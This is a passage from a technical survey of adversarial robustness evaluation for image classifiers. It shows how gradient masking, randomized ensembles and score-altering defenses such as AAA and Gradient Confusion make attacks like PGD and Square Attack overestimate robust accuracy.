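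The MNIST models are harder to diagnose this way. APGD used their gradients to find most of the adversarial examples that Square Attack found, and nothing in the published results suggests that those gradients are zero or erratic. An evaluator using only gradient-based attacks might therefore see no warning in the indicators and still miss adversarial examples that Square Attack finds.

Running the gradient-based attack with a second loss is another check that takes little compute, and it exposes the problems with the ballot classifiers, the model from Atzmon and colleagues, and A3. It is less useful on the sensible adversarial learning model, where switching from the cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy under APGD only from 54.80% to about 53%. Most of the overestimate of that model's robustness showed up only when the attack targeted specific wrong classes.

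## A masking front end and randomized ensembles

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the combined models kept 88% to 96% accuracy under PGD. Square Attack reduced their accuracy to 2% or less, so the gradient-free check worked as intended. They then built ensembles of three of these models, with one picked at random for each query. Square Attack left these ensembles with at least 74% accuracy, although an attacker who knew how they worked could break them as easily as the single models.

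### A front end that barely changes the image

The front end is DnCNN, a standard convolutional network for removing noise from images. It has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output, so the layers in between only have to produce a correction r(x):

f(x) = x + r(x)

The backbone, a classifier that Boytsov and colleagues had already trained, then labels f(x). They froze the backbone and trained only the front end, using PGD to generate adversarial examples against the combined model. The learning rate was very small, around 10⁻⁶, and training lasted at most one pass through the data, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens. The combined models kept practically all of the backbone's accuracy on unperturbed images, and the method worked on every model they tried, across three datasets.

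Nothing in this design should block a gradient. It has no rounding step like JPEG's and no long loop like PixelDefend's, and engineers normally add skip connections to help gradients pass through deep networks. Boytsov and colleagues recorded the gradients during PGD and found no undefined or infinite values and no unusual share of tiny ones. The gradients of models with a front end differed only in having more extreme values, by one or two orders of magnitude.

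They do not explain how the masking arises, but a correction can be tiny and still have a steep slope. Suppose the front end changes a pixel value x to

f(x) = x + 0.0005 sin(4000x)

The function f changes the pixel's value by at most 0.0005, or about an eighth of an intensity level. But its derivative is 1 + 2 cos(4000x), which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative at a third of all points. Backpropagation multiplies the backbone's gradient by this derivative, so PGD would move a third of such pixels the wrong way. Training may well have favored a function like f. A front end that hardly changes the image cannot do much to make a frozen classifier more robust, but it can lower the training loss by making PGD fail.

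Because f(x) is so close to x, the front end is also easy to bypass. Boytsov and colleagues used a variant of BPDA that ignores the front end and follows the backbone's gradient at the unprocessed image. This is close to a transfer attack from the backbone. The same method had failed completely on PixelDefend, which changes images much more.

### Square Attack against single models

The table shows the accuracy of single models with a front end, at ε = 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. ViT is a vision transformer, and finite-difference PGD is PGD with a gradient estimated from changes in the loss. Boytsov and colleagues tested 500 images per CIFAR model and 200 per ImageNet model. They give 99% confidence intervals except where an attack broke every image.

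| Backbone and data | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 ± 3% | 88 ± 4% | 75 ± 5% | 1 ± 1% | 5 ± 2% | 0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97 ± 2% | 96 ± 2% | 85 ± 4% | 1 ± 2% | 10 ± 3% | 0 ± 1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68 ± 5% | 65 ± 5% | 48 ± 6% | 2 ± 1% | 4 ± 2% | 0 ± 1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 84 ± 5% | 80 ± 5% | 59 ± 6% | 3 ± 2% | 8 ± 4% | 1 ± 1% |
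| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70 ± 8% | 68 ± 9% | 28 ± 8% | 2 ± 3% | 23 ± 8% | 0% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82 ± 8% | 79 ± 8% | 48 ± 9% | 21 ± 8% | 62 ± 9% | 0% |

PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts, so a short run does not explain its failure. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack alone shows that PGD overestimated robust accuracy by about 87 percentage points. The better losses and automatic step sizes in AutoAttack lowered the estimate by only 13 points. Square Attack had added almost nothing to AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, but here it would have accounted for nearly all of the reduction in measured accuracy.

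The front end did not hinder the gradient-free attacks. Boytsov and colleagues tested 14 combinations of backbone and dataset, each with and without a front end. Adding it changed accuracy by at most 4 points under Square Attack and at most 2 under finite-difference PGD. For single models, these results support Andriushchenko and colleagues' claim that gradient masking does not affect Square Attack.

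Finite-difference PGD was a less dependable check on ImageNet. On the ViT it left 62% accuracy, 14 points more than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, even though the model had no robustness. An evaluator who compared only those two results would have seen no sign of masking. The attack was too weak for images of this size, since it left the same ViT with 60% accuracy even without the front end. It ran for only ten steps. To save queries, it divided the image into 784 squares of 8 × 8 pixels and perturbed random groups of five together, so each step measured at most a few hundred slopes.

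### Checking that the gradient was at fault

Finite-difference PGD takes the same kind of two-sided difference as SPSA, but it shifts one small group of color values at a time. With an accurate gradient available, this coarse estimate should do worse than the real thing. Boytsov and colleagues confirmed this on three ordinary adversarially trained networks without a front end, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images:

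| Model | No attack | Finite-difference PGD | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65 ± 2% | 53 ± 2% | 42 ± 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76 ± 2% | 62 ± 2% | 53 ± 2% |
| ResNet-101 | 78 ± 2% | 65 ± 2% | 52 ± 2% |

Accuracy on these networks was 9 to 13 points higher under the finite-difference attack than under ordinary PGD, but on the ResNet-18 with a front end it was 83 points lower. A reversal of that size is hard to explain without masking. This kind of control would make many other gradient-free checks easier to interpret.

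The accuracy curves also suggest gradient masking. When Boytsov and colleagues increased ε, accuracy under attack fell quickly for adversarially trained models and slowly for models with a front end. Accuracy for the front-end models stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker may replace the image with any other. With BPDA, the attack stops using the front end's gradient and succeeds, which shows that this gradient caused the earlier failures.

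### Three models, one of them at random

Each randomized ensemble contains three models with the same architecture. For every prediction or gradient, the ensemble picks one of them with equal probability. The table compares ensembles with and without front ends.

| Ensemble | PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 ± 2% | 76 ± 5% | 66 ± 6% | – |
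| The same with front ends | 89 ± 4% | 74 ± 5% | 64 ± 5% | 3 ± 2% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 1 ± 1% | 78 ± 5% | 64 ± 6% | – |
| The same with front ends | 96 ± 2% | 81 ± 4% | 65 ± 6% | 1 ± 1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5 ± 3% | 51 ± 6% | 49 ± 5% | – |
| The same with front ends | 67 ± 5% | 54 ± 6% | 46 ± 6% | 8 ± 3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 2 ± 2% | 64 ± 6% | 46 ± 5% | – |
| The same with front ends | 81 ± 5% | 63 ± 5% | 45 ± 6% | 3 ± 1% |

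A randomized ensemble of three undefended ResNet-18s has no masking and almost no robustness. PGD reduces its accuracy to 2%, while Square Attack reduces it only to 76%. The gradient-free attack is weaker here because of the randomness, since Square Attack reduces a single undefended ResNet-18 to 1%.

Square Attack leaves 74% accuracy on the ensemble with front ends and 76% on the one without, so its results alone don't show that PGD breaks the ensemble without front ends and fails on the other. Comparing the two attacks still gives a warning about the ensemble with front ends, where Square Attack lowers accuracy 15 points more than PGD does. But taking 74% as the corrected robust accuracy would still overestimate it by about 71 points. On ImageNet, going from one model with a front end to three raised accuracy under Square Attack from 2% to 48% for ResNet-18 and from 21% to 69% for ViT,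 while BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% in every case.

These inflated figures would have looked like a breakthrough. Among the CIFAR-10 ensembles whose backbones had no adversarial training, the best kept 74% accuracy under a combination of gradient-based attacks and Square Attack. The best RobustBench model that Boytsov and colleagues list was trained with extra data and kept 71.1% under AutoAttack. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, but a researcher could still run AutoAttack on one and publish the result.

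Boytsov and colleagues were surprised that PGD succeeded against the undefended ensembles, since each gradient came from a random member. They found that the three members were similar enough for the same adversarial examples to work on all of them. The attack probably also benefits from its 50 steps, which use each member about 17 times and so combine the three members' gradients.

### How randomness misleads a random search

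Boytsov and colleagues do not explain why Square Attack does so badly on ensembles, but its acceptance rule may be the reason. The attack stores the lowest margin loss so far and keeps a new image only if its loss is lower. This comparison is exact on a deterministic model, but on a randomized ensemble the two losses often come from different members.

An example ensemble has members A, B and C, and A is the least certain of the correct class. The table gives each member's margin loss on the current image and on two candidates.

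| Image | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

If the ensemble uses A for the current image, the attack records a best loss of 1.0. Candidate 1 is better for every member, but two times out of three the ensemble scores it with B or C, and the attack discards it because the loss is 3.0. Candidate 2 is worse on average, but the attack accepts it whenever the ensemble scores it with A, because 0.4 is less than 1.0.

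The attack never rescores the current image, so one lucky low score remains the score to beat. Once that score is 0.4, a result from B or C has no effect unless it is below 0.4. The search is then in effect an attack on A alone, and it wastes two-thirds of its queries.

The stopping rule makes this worse. Square Attack stops at the first negative margin loss, which will probably come from A. B and C may still classify the image correctly by a wide margin. If they do, and the evaluator tests the final image with a new query, the ensemble classifies it correctly two times out of three. PGD avoids this problem because it keeps no record of the best score and doesn't have to stop at the first mistake.

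Finite differences have the same problem as NES on randomized defenses, because the two losses in a pair usually come from different random draws. If the ensemble draws a member independently for every query, both queries in a pair go to the same member a third of the time, which could explain why the attack still succeeded on some images.

Randomness can interfere with queries even when nobody intended it as a defense. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, stays active if someone leaves a PyTorch model in training mode. As Boytsov and colleagues note, such a model behaves much like a randomized ensemble. An evaluator can detect this by sending the same image twice and comparing the scores. Some designers add noise on purpose, as in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

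### What averaging would cost

The obvious remedy is to score every image several times and compare the averages. In the example, the three members' losses have a standard deviation of about 1.41 on the current image and 1.18 on candidate 1. If the attack averages k random draws for each image, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

√((1.41² + 1.18²)/k) ≈ 1.84/√k

The true improvement is 0.83, so k has to be about 20 for the improvement to be twice the standard deviation. AutoAttack's limit of 5,000 queries would then cover only 250 candidates. The number of queries needed per candidate also rises steeply as the search goes on, because later improvements are smaller. An improvement one-tenth as large needs 100 times as many draws, or about 2,000 queries for a single candidate.

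An evaluator with the weights can do much better by running all three members on every candidate. That takes three forward passes and leaves no sampling error. The attack can then minimize the average margin, or the largest of the three, and stop only when every member is wrong. Testing 5,000 candidates would take 15,000 forward passes, which is feasible. The procedure also fits the usual threat model, because the attacker doesn't need to know which member the ensemble will pick at test time. Boytsov and colleagues do not report either kind of averaging for Square Attack, so their 74% shows how the standard attack performs, not what a gradient-free attack could achieve. If a defense adds continuous random noise, the attacker can't run every possible version of the model and has to sample instead.

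### EOT in practice

AutoAttack has a version for randomized models. It runs APGD with EOT, averaging 20 gradients at every step, and leaves out Square Attack. When the standard version detects randomness, it prints a warning that recommends the version for randomized models, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss.

For an ensemble of three, 20 gradients are plenty. Each member contributes between six and seven on average, and the chance that a particular member contributes none is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. The result is close to the average gradient of the ensemble. This helps the attack if each member's gradient is informative, but not if all three front ends mask the gradient.

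Boytsov and colleagues restored Square Attack and ran it after APGD with EOT on the ResNet-18 ensemble with front ends. The combination left 70 ± 6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, hardly less than the 74 ± 5% under Square Attack alone. Masking still hinders APGD when EOT handles the randomness, and the randomness still hinders Square Attack even though it avoids the masking. BPDA left 3% accuracy without explicit averaging.

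EOT does work on ensembles without front ends, as Croce and Hein had already found for other randomized defenses. To test it on a harder case, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different architectures, a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a ViT, so that an adversarial example for one member would be less likely to fool the rest. They adversarially trained the members at three values of ε and attacked them on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with these results:

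| Training ε | Average of members, each under its own PGD attack | Ensemble under PGD | Ensemble under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 ± 2% | 64 ± 6% | 29 ± 5% |
| 4/255 | 47 ± 2% | 67 ± 5% | 42 ± 6% |
| 8/255 | 52 ± 3% | 64 ± 6% | 47 ± 6% |

The average of the members is a useful reference point. Let aᵢ(δ) be 1 if member i classifies an image correctly after a change δ, and 0 otherwise. The attacker has to choose one δ for all three members, so

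min over δ of ⅓ Σᵢ aᵢ(δ) ≥ ⅓ Σᵢ min over δ of aᵢ(δ)

The ensemble's expected worst-case accuracy therefore cannot be lower than its members' average worst-case accuracy. Under PGD without averaging, the ensembles scored 12 to 34 points above their members' average under PGD, which could have suggested that diversity made them robust. Under AutoAttack, they scored slightly below that average. This does not contradict the inequality, because PGD gives only an upper bound on each member's worst-case accuracy.

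### Adversarially trained backbones

Boytsov and colleagues also added front ends to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 backbones. For these models, their adaptive attack was a transfer attack that used APGD to generate adversarial examples on the backbone without its front end. The table shows accuracy on 500 images at ε = 8/255. In the Square Attack column, an image counts as correct only if the model also classified it correctly under the gradient-based attacks.

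| Model | Training ε | No attack | Gradient-based attacks | With Square Attack added | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0 ± 4.3% | 15.2 ± 3.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4 ± 4.4% | 32.6 ± 4.1% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8 ± 4.3% | 43.6 ± 4.4% |
| Ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| Ensemble | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
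| Ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

Square Attack broke 257 images that had survived all the gradient-based attacks on the single model with a training ε of 2/255, but only eight on the corresponding ensemble. The transfer attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%, which is also only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so the earlier figure of 90.8% was too high by at least 72.6 points. An evaluator who had only the Square Attack result might easily attribute eight images out of 500 to ordinary variation between attacks and conclude that 90.8% was roughly right.

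The gradient-based attacks and Square Attack together also rank the three ensembles in the wrong order. Under these attacks, accuracy falls from 90.8% to 80.2% as the training ε increases, whereas under the transfer attack it rises from 18.2% to 45.2%, as it should. A researcher relying on the first set of results would have picked the least robust ensemble. For single models, adding Square Attack produced the right order, even though the accuracy figures were still 17 to 26 points too high.

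Boytsov and colleagues describe the intervals in this table as 99% intervals, but most have the width of 95% intervals. For a rate of 90.8% on 500 images, a 99% interval would be about ±3.3 points. These gaps are too large for the correction to matter.

Randomization added little real robustness. Under the transfer attack, the ensembles kept between 1.6 and 3 points more accuracy than the single models, which is within the sampling error. The 2025 revision by Boytsov et al. ends by discussing whether randomized ensembles could still be a practical defense. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* gives a reason to doubt that they could, since it found such ensembles more vulnerable than a standard adversarially trained network under an attack called ARC.

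## Defenses that mislead query-based attacks

Square Attack failed on the randomized ensembles, although their randomness was not aimed at query attacks in particular. Other defenses target query attacks specifically, by altering the scores a model returns or adding noise to the image so that the attacker cannot tell which changes help. One such defense raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under Square Attack from 0.09% to 80.59% while leaving its weights and nearly all its predictions unchanged. Anyone who can read the original scores can still break the network as easily as before.

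### Reshaping the scores

Score-based query attacks mostly follow a greedy rule, which is to keep a change if it lowers the margin loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, turn this rule against the attacker. Their defense, AAA, is a module that rewrites the logits after the network has classified the image. It divides the possible margins between the two highest logits into intervals of length 6. If l is the true margin and c is the midpoint of its interval, the module aims to return the margin

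l′ = c − (l − c) = 2c − l

| True margin | 11.5 | 11 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned margin | 6.5 | 7 | 10 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

Suppose Square Attack's current image has a true margin of 11, but the defended model's outputs give a margin of 7. The attack rejects a better candidate with a true margin of 8, because the outputs give 10, and accepts a worse one with a true margin of 11.5, because the outputs give 6.5. To make real progress, it has to bring the true margin below 6 in a single step, and then the same problem recurs in the next interval.

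Ordinary users notice little because the returned margin never differs from the true one by more than 6 and the top class stays the same. The module also adjusts the top probability to better match how often the model is right.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after up to 2,500 queries per image. The noise defense in the third column adds random noise to each image before classification.

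| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Input noise | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.09% | 67.44% | 49.15% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.79% | 47.82% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 75.85% | 64.34% | 83.36% |
| NES | 12.24% | 81.01% | 68.19% | 85.95% |
| Bandits | 41.03% | 76.25% | 41.65% | 78.36% |

Judging by these five attacks, an evaluator would call AAA the most robust of the four models.

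### The same network with its original scores

Because AAA rarely changes the predicted class, an image that fools the network without AAA also fools it with AAA. The "undefended" column therefore shows what an attacker achieves against AAA by reading the logits before AAA rewrites them. The defended model's worst-case accuracy is at most about 0.1%, and Square Attack on the altered scores overestimates it by about 80 points.

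Chen and colleagues ran no white-box gradient attack. They concede that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness and would raise accuracy under AutoAttack in an "undesirable manner". PGD on the original logits should succeed, since the network was trained in the ordinary way and gradient-based attacks reduced a comparable network's accuracy to zero in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

Within an interval, the derivative of 2c − l is the derivative of l with its sign reversed, so PGD on the returned scores would move in the wrong direction even with a perfectly computed gradient. PGD and Square Attack could then agree on a robust accuracy that is too high.

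AAA uses no randomness, so sending the same image twice would not reveal it, but the attack results offer a clue. Square Attack probably got stuck against AAA, since going from 100 to 2,500 queries lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with 11 points on the adversarially trained network.

A hard-label attack could also expose the problem, since it ignores the scores. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, one such attack, RamBo, reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 10.38% within 2,500 queries, and it should do about as well with AAA in place. Square Attack left AAA with 63.46% accuracy under the same limit. But at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, RamBo failed on every image, so a hard-label check needs either large perturbations or many more queries.

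### Query attacks that change direction

An attacker who suspects AAA can reverse the attack by preferring higher margins to lower ones. With 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues responded with AAA-sine, a second version in which the returned margin follows a smooth wave around the true one. Its accuracy against the reversed attack was 76.41%.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke more of both versions with a small change to Square Attack. Their attack lowers the returned margin until it stops making progress, then raises it until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. They used 2,500 queries and ε = 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network had classified correctly:

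| Network | Original scores | AAA, standard attack | AAA, alternating | AAA-sine, standard attack | AAA-sine, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 73.4% | 22.2% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 79.9% | 17.5% | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.9% | 40.6% | 70.5% | 56.3% |

The alternating attack needs no access to the weights, but it leaves the model far more accurate than an ordinary attack on the original scores does. So even a query attack designed for the defense gives a poor estimate of worst-case robustness.

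Fu and colleagues then propose their own module, which makes the returned margin jump between a rising and a falling line so that neither direction is reliable. The most effective of their four attack variants left the WideResNet-50 with 60.9% accuracy, which they present as the module's worst case. But that variant, which sometimes deliberately accepts worse candidates, left the same network with 58.1% accuracy when it had no defense at all. Because the attack is so weak even against an undefended network, its result does not establish that the module withstands adaptive attacks.

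### Small random noise on the input

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that query attacks assume each output was computed from exactly the image submitted. Its defense adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image, which takes one line of code. With a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 intensity levels, a ResNet-20's accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell only from 91.34% to 90.57%, and at 0.02 it fell to 87.56%.

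How much this disturbs an attacker depends on the relative size of the two perturbations. Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient g. The attacker compares the loss at the image with the loss after a random step μu, and the defender adds noise νv₁ and νv₂ to the two queries. The attacker then measures

μ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the signal, typically of size μ‖g‖. The second is the error, typically of size √2·ν‖g‖, so the error is typically √2·ν/μ times as large as the signal. With ν = 0.01, this ratio is about 14 if the attacker uses μ = 0.001 and about 1.4 if the attacker uses μ = 0.01.

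*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* also finds the same ratio decisive and reports that NES almost never failed when both values were 0.01. But an attacker can't increase μ indefinitely, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The paper also proves an upper bound on the number of queries, and this bound grows with the ratio. But as Fu and colleagues point out, proving that the defense slows attacks would require a lower bound.

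Byun and colleagues doubt that averaging repeated queries would help the attacker, since the average score under noise can differ from the score without it. In their example, the score is the sum of the squared pixel values, and noise of 0.01 raises its average by about 15 on an ImageNet image. But this increase is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two of them. On a real network the difference would vary between images, but the defended model classifies noisy images anyway, so the attacker needs to lower the average score under noise. The better argument against averaging is that it requires more queries.

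An evaluator who has the model's weights does not have that problem, and can use expectation over transformation (EOT) or leave the noise out while searching for adversarial examples. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that noise has to be large to stop white-box attacks.

### Gradient Confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the altered scores using the network's own derivatives. Let f be the difference between the two highest probabilities, and f̃ the same difference in the probabilities that the defense returns. The defense tries to make the gradients of f and f̃ point in opposite directions:

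minimize ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

The defense may change the returned probabilities by at most 0.5 in total and must keep the top class the same. For each query, it computes the Jacobian, the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. It uses the Jacobian to find the direction in the logits that would mislead an attacker most, then searches for probabilities whose slope comes close to that direction. The calculation assumes that the returned scores change with the pixels according to the original Jacobian. Javeri and colleagues justify this approximation mainly by its results.

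The experiments used Bandits, Square Attack and SignHunter on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels, on CIFAR-10. Each attack had 1,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for the first three attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Input noise | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 98.03% | 41.47% | 38.08% | 28.12% |
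| Square Attack | 99.38% | 80.52% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 66.49% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.78% | 82.90% | 66.78% | 38.59% |

On an ImageNet vision transformer, Gradient Confusion lowered Square Attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA-sine did better, at 26.74%.

The defense seems to mislead attacks less than its objective was designed to. On ten ImageNet images, the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the returned scores ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, and was often near 50°. Opposite directions would give 180°, and at any angle below 90°, a small step against the returned gradient also lowers the true loss. By Javeri and colleagues' own formula for small random steps, an angle of 50° makes a comparison wrong 28% of the time (50/180). That would slow a random search but not stop it, so something else, perhaps jumps in the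 returned scores, probably contributes to the defense's success.

When Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion on CIFAR-10, it needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most successes therefore came from the starting stripes or the first few squares. Restarting from new stripes and checking only the predicted class might succeed on more images, but Javeri and colleagues do not report testing this.

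Javeri and colleagues claim that Gradient Confusion withstands adaptive attacks because it held up against two variants of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One variant averages ten outputs per image, which cannot help against a defense that returns the same output every time. It succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when it gets stuck and succeeded on 30.12%. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.12% as the worst case, although the ordinary Square Attack reached 33.83%. Pendulum succeeded more often against AAA-sine, at 40.53%, but neither variant was a serious attempt to exploit how Gradient Confusion works.

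Javeri and colleagues report no white-box gradient attack. Their defense never changes the network's top class, so any image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. Square Attack, using the undefended network's scores, fooled that network on 99.38% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the defense has almost no worst-case robustness.

### Resisting queries and resisting every attack

These defenses have a legitimate purpose. Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers often see only a model's outputs, and that a service cannot simply hide its scores because users need to know how confident the model is. Square Attack can reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 39.38% with 100 queries. Adversarial training helps, but the adversarially trained network in their comparison had only 87.02% accuracy on unperturbed images, while AAA does not reduce accuracy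 and adds very little computation. Byun and colleagues add that queries take time and money, and that thousands of similar images may make an administrator suspicious. Forcing an attacker to use many more queries can therefore prevent some attacks.

However, a black-box attacker can switch to hard-label or transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not protect against these, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Adversarial training does change the predictions. Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

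A model that is robust in the worst case also resists query-based attacks, because queries cannot find adversarial examples that do not exist. The reverse does not hold, even for a model with some real robustness. When Chen and colleagues added AAA to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy under Square Attack rose from 67.44% to 80.13%. AAA had not removed any adversarial examples, so the network's worst-case accuracy was still at most 67.44%.

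### Evaluating with full access

An evaluator with the weights should run both gradient-based attacks and Square Attack on the logits from before any module rewrites them. If the module keeps the top class, the resulting adversarial examples also fool the complete model, which the evaluator can confirm by testing them on that model.

This shortcut works only for components that come after classification. PixelDefend alters the image before classification and so changes which images the model gets wrong. The attack therefore has to include it. The attack also has to include input noise, which requires EOT and a final test of each image on new noise draws.

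If a defense is meant to slow down attackers who can only query the model, attacks that use the returned scores are still worth running. The evaluator should report the results as accuracy after a stated number of queries, separately from the robust accuracy measured with full access to the model.
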